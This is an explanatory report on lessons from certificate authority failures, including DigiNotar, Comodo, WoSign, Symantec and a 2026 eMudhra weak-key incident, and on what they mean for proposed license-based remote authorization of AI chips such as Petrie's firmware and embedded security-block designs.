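# Lessons from public key infrastructure failures for remote authorization of AI hardware

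## What is a license for an AI chip, and how is it like a web certificate?

Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the set of keys, certificates, organizations and rules that a device uses to decide whose digital signatures to accept. Its most familiar use is on the web. Since the mid-1990s, browsers have checked a signed certificate from a site before opening a page over an encrypted connection.

Since 2024 a handful of researchers have proposed something similar for the specialized chips that train and run large AI models. A chip built to these proposals would run only while it held a recent license, a short signed message that permits a set amount of work. The signer might be a regulator, a chipmaker or several governments together. Once the chip had done the permitted work, it would stop or slow drastically until a new license arrived. The proposals use the web's cryptography and would inherit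 some of its problems, so thirty years of web certificates are probably the closest thing to evidence on how chip licensing might go wrong.

### How a browser checks a website

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers: a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the three match. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from the public key with today's computers.

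The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is common on the web and used in one of the chip designs, lets a checker verify a signature without knowing any secret. Everyone agrees in advance on a curve, a rule for adding points on it, and a point G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times. To sign, the key's owner condenses the message into a number z, picks a fresh random number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (z + rd)/k, with all the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). The checker computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and confirms that its horizontal coordinate is r. This works because Q = dG, so the point equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG.

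A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular message, but not who the holder is. A certificate helps identify the holder by linking a name to their public key. For example, the certificate for a bank's website at bank.example is a small file containing that name, the bank's public key, start and end dates, and the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organization whose signatures browsers accept. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking them to put a particular value at a particular address on the site.

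A CA normally keeps its most valuable key, the root key, offline and uses it to certify a second key, called the intermediate. The CA then signs website certificates with the intermediate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of root public keys, chosen by a group at each software maker called its root program. The bank's certificate therefore depends on a short chain, in which a root on the browser's list certifies the intermediate and the intermediate certifies bank.example.

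When a customer opens the site, the bank's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser is the relying party, meaning that it checks a signature and acts on the result. It checks that the name in the bank's certificate matches the address the customer asked for and that today's date falls between its start and end dates. It uses the intermediate's public key to verify the signature on the bank's certificate, confirms that the intermediate is allowed to sign certificates for others, and uses a root key from its own list to verify the intermediate's certificate. Some browsers also look for proof that the CA entered the certificate in a public log, or for notice that the CA has withdrawn it.

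Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy of the bank's. To prevent this from working, the browser includes a nonce, a random number used only once, in its opening message, and the server has to sign the exchange, including the nonce, with the bank's private key. If any of the checks fails, the browser shows a warning or drops the connection.

### From export controls to an expiring permission

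Chip licensing grew out of a problem with export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but those rules apply at the point of sale and give little control over a chip afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts one reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of the controls, asked the public for technical ideas.

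Two proposals for licensing AI chips appeared ten days apart in January 2024. The first, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed an "operating license", under which a hardened security module on each data-center chip would block the chip unless it held an up-to-date license key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as paid software stops without a product key. The module would also require current firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip.

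The second was a working paper from RAND, a research organization, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, who called the idea offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the RAND scheme into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license states an amount of work. The meter measures the chip's use in the terms the regulator cares about, which could be running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle slows the chip when the licensed amount runs out. In the RAND version, a chip without a license falls to 1% of its performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

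Licenses for AI chips need constant renewal because a regulator can't rely on sending a chip a command to stop. The chip's owner controls which messages reach it and can block that command. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch. If the chip needs a new message to keep running, the owner gains nothing by blocking messages. Engineers say such a chip fails closed, meaning it stops without a valid license, whereas a fail-open device would keep running.

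An issuer can decline to sign a chip's next license, but it cannot take back one the chip already holds. CNAS wrote at the end of 2024 that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and did not advocate one. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a pause button that governments could use to halt compute-intensive AI development. Which description fits depends mostly on how much work each license permits and how many licenses an owner has saved up.

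### The 2024 design: a firmware update

The CNAS and RAND reports surveyed many mechanisms and did not specify the details of this one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the simplest version the researcher James Petrie could devise, which a chipmaker might send as an update to chips already in use.

The license is a small file signed by the regulator. It contains a device ID that identifies one chip, a license ID that serves as a serial number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which is a little under seven days of continuous running at a typical speed of about 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they follow running time closely. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so a mismatch between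 them could expose tampering.

The chip then goes through a loop:

1. At power-on it runs secure boot, a check that the chipmaker signed the firmware. Without this step, an owner could load firmware with the licensing code removed.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for a license and applies four tests. The device ID must match its own. The license ID must be higher than any it has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number (not negative, for example). The signature must verify under the regulator's public key.
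3. If no license passes, the chip sends out an error message requesting one and does no computation.
4. If one passes, the chip records the license ID and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Each test prevents one kind of cheating. The signature stops forgery, and the device ID stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one license. The rising license ID stops an owner from reusing a license on the same chip, but only if the owner cannot rewrite the memory where the chip records the ID. Petrie suggests keeping this record in one-way fuses, which chips already use to track firmware versions. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, which limits the number of licenses it can use in its lifetime. A chip with no suitable memory can instead put random data into a request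 every time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply to that particular request.

The owner would collect device IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The regulator would sign the licenses, and the chipmaker's servers could deliver them. Petrie would rather not have the chipmaker decide who gets licenses, since refusing its own customers would be bad publicity.

This design also has a chain of trust. The regulator's public key sits inside the firmware, and the chip accepts the firmware because the chipmaker signed it. The chipmaker's key therefore ranks above the regulator's, roughly as a browser maker ranks above every CA because it ships the list of trusted roots. A thief with the chipmaker's private key could sign firmware that replaces the regulator's public key or drops the license check. Petrie names this danger alongside theft of the regulator's private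 key. The scheme therefore has at least two secrets to protect, even though only one of them signs licenses.

Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment within a year. Petrie based these estimates on Nvidia's public description of its H100 chip, which mentions secure boot and protection against reverting to old firmware, and did not know how much secure memory the H100 has to spare. The design has only one license check and one halting mechanism, and a skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory might disable either.

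### The 2025 design: thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) starts from that weakness. Its design repeats the licensing check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block works independently and controls a small operation that the chip needs. One block might handle additions, while another might route a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

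Every block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, using an on-chip circuit that picks up electrical noise. Other logic on the chip gathers the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authorizer, who holds the signing key. The authorizer signs a license valid for only one nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature with ECDSA, using a public key that the manufacturer hardwired into the circuit, and adds a set amount to its allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation the block performs subtracts one. At zero, the block halts its piece of essential logic, which the rest of the chip depends on, so the chip's results become garbage.

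The nonce replaces both the device ID and the license ID used in the firmware version. No other block will have the same nonce, and the same block will not produce it again, so the chip needs no permanent record of used licenses. The blocks also contain nothing worth stealing, since they hold only a public key.

A license could in theory work a second time if a block repeated an old nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any previously licensed one at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. The inputs given for that total (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licenses per block per day, five years) actually multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the estimate is about ten times too high. This error hardly matters compared with the assumption that the nonces are random. An attacker who could bias the generator into repeating nonces could reuse licenses, so Petrie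 proposes mixing several sources of noise and adding some blocks that use a counter in permanent memory instead of random numbers.

The blocks are small. A compact ECDSA circuit takes just under 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The effect of fitting thousands of extra circuits into a chip's layout is harder to estimate, and Petrie accepts that it could complicate the physical design. The nonces also have to be sent out of the data center. At 16 bytes each, they come to about 16 kilobytes for 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes for 10,000. Even these small amounts might worry the operator of a data center that deliberately has no outside connection.

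Using many blocks makes physical attacks much harder, because an attacker must defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic next to them, and then do the same on the next chip. It helps much less against a failure that all the blocks share. If every block accepts the same public key, anyone who steals the matching private key can unlock them all, however many there are. Petrie proposes using different signing keys for different batches of chips, and having some blocks rely on pre-shared secret keys or on no cryptography at all.

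### What anyone has built

According to Ansari, nobody had publicly shown a working prototype of an AI chip with a hardware off-switch as of April 2026. Ansari's review of twenty governance mechanisms classes such switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It classes license checks as near-term where they build on security features that AI chips already have for commercial customers, but not where they must withstand a state that physically holds the chips. The ratings come from published literature, so they would miss an unannounced project inside a chipmaker. At the end of 2024, CNAS likewise found no widely deployed technical means of stopping an unauthorized person from using an AI chip after export.

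Some similar systems already exist. Intel On Demand required customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of Intel processors, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use. That precedent now looks weaker. In *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, Shilov reported that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and doubted that the product had ever been widely adopted. Intel On Demand also needed less security than a license for AI chips would, because a customer who broke the lock would have gained only some extra processor features, which no government would fight over. The closest thing to a prototype for AI is a November 2023 demonstration described by Wired (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict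 unauthorized use of an AI model, but the chip could still run anything else.

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a deployable chip licensing system, with most of the work going into tamper resistance. Ansari uses an estimate that wide deployment would take about four more years.

### Where a licensed chip differs from a browser

A browser's owner wants its certificate check to work and has every reason to install updates, because accepting a false certificate for bank.example would cost them money. A licensed chip's owner may want the check to fail. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly meant guarding users' secrets from outsiders, while here the users could be the attackers. The main adversary in the 2025 design is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and the harder case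 is a government doing the same openly. Commercial hardware is not ready for either. Nvidia has described sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for the security features of the H100's generation.

Many of the web's remedies reach users as browser updates. These may not carry over to AI chips, because a hostile owner will decline an update that closes a loophole. Licensing gives the issuer some leverage, since it can refuse to renew a license until the owner installs the new firmware. CNAS lists forced updating among the benefits of licensing.

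The web also has many certificate issuers, while a licensing scheme may have only one. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of CAs, and as a rule any of them can sign for any website, so an attacker can pick the weakest. But a root program can expel a bad CA, and that CA's customers can move to another. With a single licensing authority, an attacker has no weaker issuer to pick, but licensees have no other issuer to move to if that authority proves bad. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers arrangements in between. In one, a license from any government in a set is enough, which has the same weakness as the web because security depends on the most careless government. In another, all or a majority of the governments must sign. One stolen key is then not enough to issue a license, but a few members, or just one if the rule is unanimity, can block every license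 by not signing. Ansari classes approval by several parties as speculative, and lists what to do when a signatory fails to respond as an open question.

A mistake by the signer also causes different harm in the two systems. An attacker who has a wrongly issued certificate for bank.example and can divert the bank's traffic can pose as the bank until the certificate expires or browsers stop accepting it. A wrongly issued license gives someone computing power that the rules were meant to deny them, and whatever they make with it, such as a trained model, outlasts the license.

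A wrongly refused license has almost no counterpart on the web, where a site that one CA turns away can apply to another. Under the firmware design, a lawful owner's chips would halt. At RAND's 1% of normal speed, a day's work would take more than three months, which for most businesses is effectively a halt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. Petrie makes it a security goal that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, and proposes licenses that last for days so that a network failure does not shut down a data center. But such leeway helps a smuggler as much as a hospital, since the chip cannot detect which of them it belongs to.

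## How have certificate authorities been compromised?

Petrie names theft of a private signing key as a danger to chip licensing, but certificate authorities (CAs) have mostly failed in other ways. In seven of the best-recorded cases, there is no sign that anyone stole a CA's private key. Intruders, customers or the CAs themselves produced bad certificates without removing the key, and one group of researchers reused a genuine signature without access to the key.

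Most of the effort in protecting a certificate authority (CA) goes into securing its private key. A CA normally keeps the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses private keys without revealing them. An HSM stops a thief from copying the key, but it will still sign whatever the CA's own software sends it.

### Intrusion at Comodo and DigiNotar

Comodo, one of the largest CAs in 2011, relied on partner companies, called registration authorities, to check applicants and order certificates for them. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), an attacker broke into one partner's account, created a new username and password, and ordered nine certificates. They covered sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, Skype and Mozilla, plus "global trustee", which is not a website. The digital rights group EFF thought the last was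 probably a CA certificate that could have been used to impersonate any site. Comodo's keys stayed safe in its HSMs, but the attacker didn't need them because the signing system accepted orders from an authorized account.

An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates, declaring them invalid before their expiry date. But browsers did not reliably learn of revocations, so Mozilla also released a version of Firefox with a built-in block on the certificates' serial numbers. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) dates that release to 22 March, a week after the break-in. Mozilla had kept quiet until then because it feared attackers would block the update, and it later called its silence the wrong decision.

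Comodo had signed all nine fraudulent certificates directly with a root key. If it had used an intermediate certificate, browsers could have blocked just that intermediate. Blocking the root would have disrupted at least 85,000 websites, by EFF's count. Mozilla asked Comodo to give each partner its own intermediate.

DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA that served government bodies and notaries, suffered a far worse breach that summer. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the break-in. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the office network, and on 1 July reached the supposedly separate segment that held its eight CA servers. The intruder issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. Staff found out nine days later, when a repaired automated test showed that the certificates did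 not match the office records. They revoked the ones they knew of and hired a security firm, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. By the end of July, they believed they had contained the problem.

One certificate they missed was valid for any address ending in google.com. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file, which the investigators later recovered. From 4 August someone used this certificate to intercept connections to Google across Iran, probably by feeding false entries to the servers that translate website names into network addresses. The certificate passed every ordinary check, but Chrome also contains a record of the certificates that Google's own sites should have. The false certificate came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google forum. DigiNotar revoked it the next day.

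Browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server from 298,140 distinct internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check. The forum post came forty days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in. The blog Freedom to Tinker concluded that DigiNotar seemed to have intended never to disclose the break-in.

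DigiNotar's records were too damaged for any remedy short of removing its roots. The investigators counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The logs were kept on CA servers that the intruder fully controlled, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out more. For 198 of the 531, the investigators had no serial number, which a CA needs to revoke a certificate. They also had 236 serial numbers without certificates and could not match the two lists. The intruder might also have copied genuine certificates, keeping the same serial numbers and dates but changing the public key.

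Investigators could not tell from DigiNotar's hardware security module (HSM) which keys the intruder could have used. Someone had to insert a smart card to activate each key, but DigiNotar could produce no record of when the cards were used. Several keys must have been active anyway, because the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates with them. Investigators could clear only one CA, which handled retail payments and whose card had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion.

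The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its legitimate customers needed 58,000 new certificates, according to a summary that Peter, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, compiled from press and technical reports.

### Signing power in the wrong hands

An intermediate certificate and an ordinary website certificate are the same kind of file, and one field determines whether the holder may sign certificates for others. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) explains that a holder with that permission has the CA's full authority and can create a certificate for any website.

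TürkTrust, a Turkish CA, granted this permission twice by accident. According to the company's account in *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST* (Ozarar, 2013), its engineers used templates for different kinds of certificates and, for a test, had added two that granted signing power. In mid-2011 they copied the test system's templates onto the live system. On 8 August the live system applied the two wrong templates to orders from customers who had asked for ordinary certificates. Two days later another order failed because the copying had deleted the template it needed. The engineers fixed this by replacing the whole set of templates, but nobody checked the certificates already issued from the two wrong ones.

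One of the two customers had its certificate revoked before using it. The other used its certificate on a webmail server for more than a year, apparently unaware that it could sign other certificates. On 6 December 2012 the customer moved it to a firewall set up to inspect encrypted traffic. The firewall then seems to have begun using the certificate to generate others automatically, including one for Google. Chrome detected the Google certificate on 24 December, and Google blocked the intermediate certificate the next day through an update to Chrome. Ozarar argued that nobody had acted dishonestly, which fits the known facts, though the same mistake would have been just as useful to a spy.

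Trustwave, an American CA, deliberately sold a company an intermediate like those TürkTrust issued by accident, so that a device on the company's network could read its employees' encrypted traffic to any website. The key was stored in an HSM from which it could not be extracted, and Trustwave inspected the premises to make sure that nobody could carry the device to another network. Computerworld's *Trustwave admits issuing man-in-the-middle digital certificate, Mozilla debates punishment* (2012) also reported Trustwave's defense that such sales were common in the industry. But the website owners had not agreed to certificates in their names, and Mozilla's policy listed issuing certificates without that agreement as a ground for excluding a CA.

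Trustwave itself disclosed the arrangement in February 2012 and revoked the intermediate. In Mozilla's public thread *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, a Mozilla official dated the intermediate to April 2011, but a copy of the certificate posted there is valid from April 2010. By either date, it had existed for at least ten months. After a long argument, Mozilla blocked the intermediate but did not remove Trustwave's roots.

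### A forged signature without a stolen key

A signer condenses a message to a short number called its hash (z in ECDSA) and signs only the hash. If two messages have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. A good hash function makes such pairs, called collisions, practically impossible to find. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(k/2) attempts for a k-bit hash, or 2^64 for the 128-bit function MD5. Researchers published a much faster method for MD5 in 2004, and by 2008 a PC could find a collision in seconds.

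Collisions between arbitrary strings don't let anyone forge a certificate. A forger needs two files that are both meaningful and have the same hash. In 2007 Marc Stevens showed how to get them. For any two beginnings P and P′, it is possible to compute filler blocks C and C′ such that

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

for any ending S, where ‖ means that one string follows another.

Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used an MD5 collision against a real CA. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and the other an intermediate with signing power. They bought the first from a commercial CA that still signed with MD5 and copied its signature onto the second. The CA had never seen the second certificate, but all common browsers would have accepted it and anything signed with it. The forger has to predict everything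 the CA will write into the certificate, so a random serial number would have stopped the attack. Sotirov and colleagues recommended random serial numbers only as a stopgap, since the lasting fix was to stop using MD5. Most CAs had already stopped by 30 December 2008, when the researchers announced their result, but the attack needed only one CA that still used it.

### Careless and dishonest issuance

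SHA-1, the usual successor to MD5, also weakened, and industry rules barred CAs from issuing certificates with SHA-1 signatures from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced this by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date after the deadline, but the CA writes the start date and so could backdate a certificate to pass the check.

Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identified 62 SHA-1 certificates that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had back-dated to December 2015. All 62 were dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with times spread around the clock, whereas WoSign's other certificates of that type followed office hours closely enough to show a lunch break. Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from independent public logs that were 10 to 28 days later than their start date. WoSign admitted misissuing those six and two others, blamed delays and a software bug for the six, and maintained that the rest were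 genuine.

The motive was probably commercial. Payment companies had old equipment that could not handle anything newer than SHA-1. One of them, the Australian firm Tyro, began using a SHA-1 certificate the day after its old one expired in June 2016. The new certificate also bore the date 20 December 2015. It came from StartCom, an Israeli CA that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla, which broke Mozilla's rules.

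The investigation of WoSign began in August 2016, when the software-hosting company GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* traces this to 2015, when a university administrator found that anyone who controlled one subdomain could get a WoSign certificate for the whole domain. The administrator demonstrated the flaw on GitHub and reported it to WoSign, which did not tell the browser makers. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from both companies and phase out the old ones.

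Symantec's failures were more careless than WoSign's and went on for longer. In 2015, Google found an unauthorized google.com certificate in the public logs, and it emerged that Symantec had issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without asking their owners, according to SSLMate. In January 2017, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, found more than 100 others that Symantec had issued without proper checks. The inquiry that followed showed that Symantec had let several outside organizations issue certificates without adequate oversight and had known for some time that their security was poor, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Google estimated that 30,000 certificates had been misissued, a figure Symantec called "exaggerated and misleading", as The Hacker News (2017) reported. Chrome withdrew trust in stages, ending in October 2018, and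 Symantec sold its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert.

CAs had little reason to behave better. Matsumoto and Reischuk point out in *Certificates-as-an-Insurance* that a CA gets paid whether or not the certificate is correct, that some advertise fast issuance, and that many disclaim liability in their contracts. A CA that discloses a breach loses customers, so it is tempted to stay silent, as DigiNotar did.

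Outside auditors have a poor record in these cases. TürkTrust passed an audit in November 2011, after it had issued both faulty certificates. Trustwave's auditor checked the issuance of the intermediate certificate but not its use. Symantec's clean audits covered July 2015 to June 2016, and Symantec told Mozilla that 127 improper test certificates dated from outside that period, before June 2012 or after June 2016. WoSign's annual audit did not mention the problems reported in 2015, and Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. An audit covers only a set period and scope, and it depends heavily on what the CA chooses to disclose.

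| Case | What the attacker or CA could sign | Who noticed | How long it took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Nine certificates, ordered through a partner's account | Comodo | Almost no time; Firefox's fix took a week | Revocation and blocklists in browsers |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Any name; at least 531 certificates | DigiNotar's staff, then a Gmail user in Iran | 9 days, then another 40 until it became public | Removal of its roots, then bankruptcy |
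| TürkTrust, 2011–12 | Any name, by two customers | Chrome | 16 months after the mistake | Browser blocks on both intermediates |
| Trustwave, disclosed 2012 | Any name, by a customer's device | Trustwave | At least 10 months | Revocation of the intermediate; the roots stayed |
| MD5 forgery, 2008 | Any name, with a forged intermediate | The researchers who made it | 4 years after the first MD5 collisions | CAs giving up MD5 |
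| WoSign, 2015–16 | Any name, with false dates | GitHub, then Mozilla | About a year for the GitHub certificates | Removal by the major browsers |
| Symantec, to 2017 | Any name, partly through unsupervised partners | Google and Ayer | Years | Staged removal by October 2018 |

### Why the weakest issuer sets the standard

Google was not a customer of DigiNotar, a certificate authority (CA) whose customers were overwhelmingly Dutch. An intruder at DigiNotar could still impersonate Google in Iran, because browsers accepted any trusted CA's signature for any domain name. Google could not have protected its users by choosing a more careful CA. Its defense was to keep a record of its own certificates in Chrome, which it could do because it also makes the browser.

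In 2011, EFF counted about 1,500 CA certificates, controlled by around 650 organizations, and every browser user implicitly trusted all of them. If each organization had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be 1 − 0.999^650, or about 48%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, and failures aren't really independent (the DigiNotar intruder left the same signature in a script as the Comodo attacker), but the calculation shows how the system can be unreliable even when each organization is very reliable.

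At the same rate, a single licensing authority would have a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and a scheme that accepted a license from any one of five governments would have about a 0.5% chance. Having so few issuers is the clearest advantage a chip licensing scheme has over the web, but it doesn't prevent any of the ways a single issuer can fail. These estimates also assume that a government agency would be as reliable as an average CA.

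### Which failures carry over to a licensing authority

Comodo's failure applies most directly to AI hardware authorization. Under Petrie's firmware design, someone who took over a lawful customer's account on the regulator's web portal, or an account at a company that files requests for its customers, could order licenses for smuggled chips without compromising the signing key. Having a single issuer doesn't reduce this risk, which depends on how many accounts can place an order and how well the authority checks each one.

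Whether an intruder could misuse an authority's key as at DigiNotar depends on how often the authority signs. Investigators could rule out misuse of DigiNotar's payments CA because its smart card had stayed in a vault. On the assumptions behind Petrie's 2025 design, an authority serving a million chips would sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Its key would have to be active all the time, so an intruder who reached the signing servers could use it as DigiNotar's intruder did. The firmware design, with roughly one license per chip per week, would need about 143,000 signatures a day for a million chips. That is still too many to approve individually by hand, but an authority could perhaps sign them in supervised batches.

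The two designs also differ in what an intruder could take away. Under the 2025 design, an intruder who did not get the key would have only single-use licenses that soon ran out. In the firmware design, the chip checks only that the allowance written in the license is sensible, so an intruder could sign one license large enough to last for years unless that check included a strict upper limit.

Recovering from a compromise like DigiNotar's would be much harder with AI chips. Browser makers deleted DigiNotar's roots, and its customers bought certificates elsewhere. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody can delete it from a chip already sold. In the firmware design, an update could deliver a new key, and the authority could normally force owners to install it by withholding licenses. But an owner who has the stolen key can sign their own licenses and has no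 reason to install the update. Petrie suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips, which would limit how many chips are exposed in this way but would not help with the exposed ones.

TürkTrust's mistake could not happen in either of Petrie's designs as described, because the chip checks a license against a single public key and no field in a license lets its holder sign others. The risk would return if the authority began to delegate signing. A cloud company with an isolated data center might well ask for its own signing device so that license requests never had to leave the building. Trustwave's customer had much the same arrangement, including the HSM and inspections of the premises.

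The MD5 forgery probably would not carry over, since it relied on an applicant who controlled a long stretch of the signed file, and a license has little room for applicant-chosen data. Retiring a weak algorithm would be harder for chips than it was for the web. CAs and browsers could switch to a new hash function, although some CAs took years, whereas a chip with an ECDSA checker built into its circuits can't switch. If ECDSA were broken, owners of older chips would press the authority for exceptions, as the payment companies with old terminals did.

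Misissuance for profit should be less of a problem if a regulator signs the licenses, since it has no competitors and need not charge by the license. The problem could return if chipmakers signed them, because they would be licensing their own customers. A government that signs licenses might instead be tempted to favor its own projects. WoSign's false dates show that a relying party accepts whatever the issuer writes in a signed file.

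All of these failures would also be harder to notice with licenses. To use a forged certificate, an attacker has to show it to a victim, and victims' browsers exposed the forged Google certificates from both DigiNotar and TürkTrust. A forged license would go only to a chip whose owner wants the forgery to work. The real authority might notice that the chip had stopped requesting new licenses, but the same thing would happen if the owner had scrapped the chip or switched it off.

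## What went wrong at the certificate authority eMudhra?

In October 2026 an outsider obtained the private keys to eight intermediate certificates of eMudhra, a company in Bengaluru and one of very few Indian CAs with roots that the major browsers accepted. The outsider did not have to break into anything, because eMudhra had generated the keys so badly that anyone with a copy of the public certificates could work out the private keys in under a second. The keys had been vulnerable for almost eighteen months.

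A researcher who goes by Wayne reported the compromise to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on Saturday 17 October. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, provides the signatures, which anyone can check against the public keys in eMudhra's certificates.

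### Private keys smaller than 256

An ECDSA public key is the point dG, where d is the private key. eMudhra used a standard curve called P-384, on which d should be a random 384-bit number, with about 2^384 possible values. The best known method of finding d from the public key is faster than trying them all, but it still takes around 2^192 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

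*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight private keys on a laptop. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each was 47 zero bytes followed by one nonzero byte, so an attacker has at most 255 candidates to try. The attacker compares the curve's generator point, G, with the public key in the certificate, then keeps adding G and comparing again until the two match. Finding the key 4 takes four comparisons. According to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026), an AI agent later did the whole job from a single prompt.

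Six of the eight intermediates were for website certificates, so an attacker with one of those keys could have forged a certificate for any site. The other two were for code signing, which confirms who published a program.

The certificates looked normal. The point 4G lies on the curve, so it passes the usual validity check for public keys, and Helme notes that the only way to find the weakness is to try small private keys. Bad luck could not explain the weak keys, because a working random number generator would produce a value below 256 about once in 10^113 attempts, and eMudhra had eight such values.

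### A rehearsal that replaced the real keys

eMudhra made the keys on 30 April 2025 at a key generation ceremony, the scripted procedure by which a CA creates its most important keys. Such keys normally never leave the hardware security module (HSM) that creates them, but these were supposed to travel. Some of eMudhra's customers had data-sovereignty requirements, meaning that certain data had to stay in their own region, and eMudhra planned to run the new intermediates from data centers in the United States and Europe.

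An HSM can wrap a private key, meaning encrypt it so that it can leave the device safely, and another HSM can then unwrap it. eMudhra approved a change to its usual ceremony so that staff could rehearse both steps.

*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the explanation eMudhra then gave Mozilla and Google. The script created a proper set of keys inside the HSM, then wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it again. This left two objects with the same label for each CA, and eMudhra's staff did not realize that their contents differed. The original was a sound key, but the re-imported copy was one of the tiny numbers. eMudhra used the copies to prepare its certificate requests, and its own root signed them.

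In an early comment, an eMudhra employee blamed weak keys "created onboard", which suggests that the HSM itself generated them. According to a later Czech news report, however, Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* (November 2026), eMudhra had written its own Python script to move keys between HSMs, and an error in it cut each private value down to a single byte. If the script kept one byte of each random key, the results should be spread evenly from 0 to 255 with an average near 127.5. The eight values average 127.4, which fits this explanation, though eight numbers can't prove much. If Krčmář's account is right, the HSM generated the keys correctly and then accepted the damaged copies from the script.

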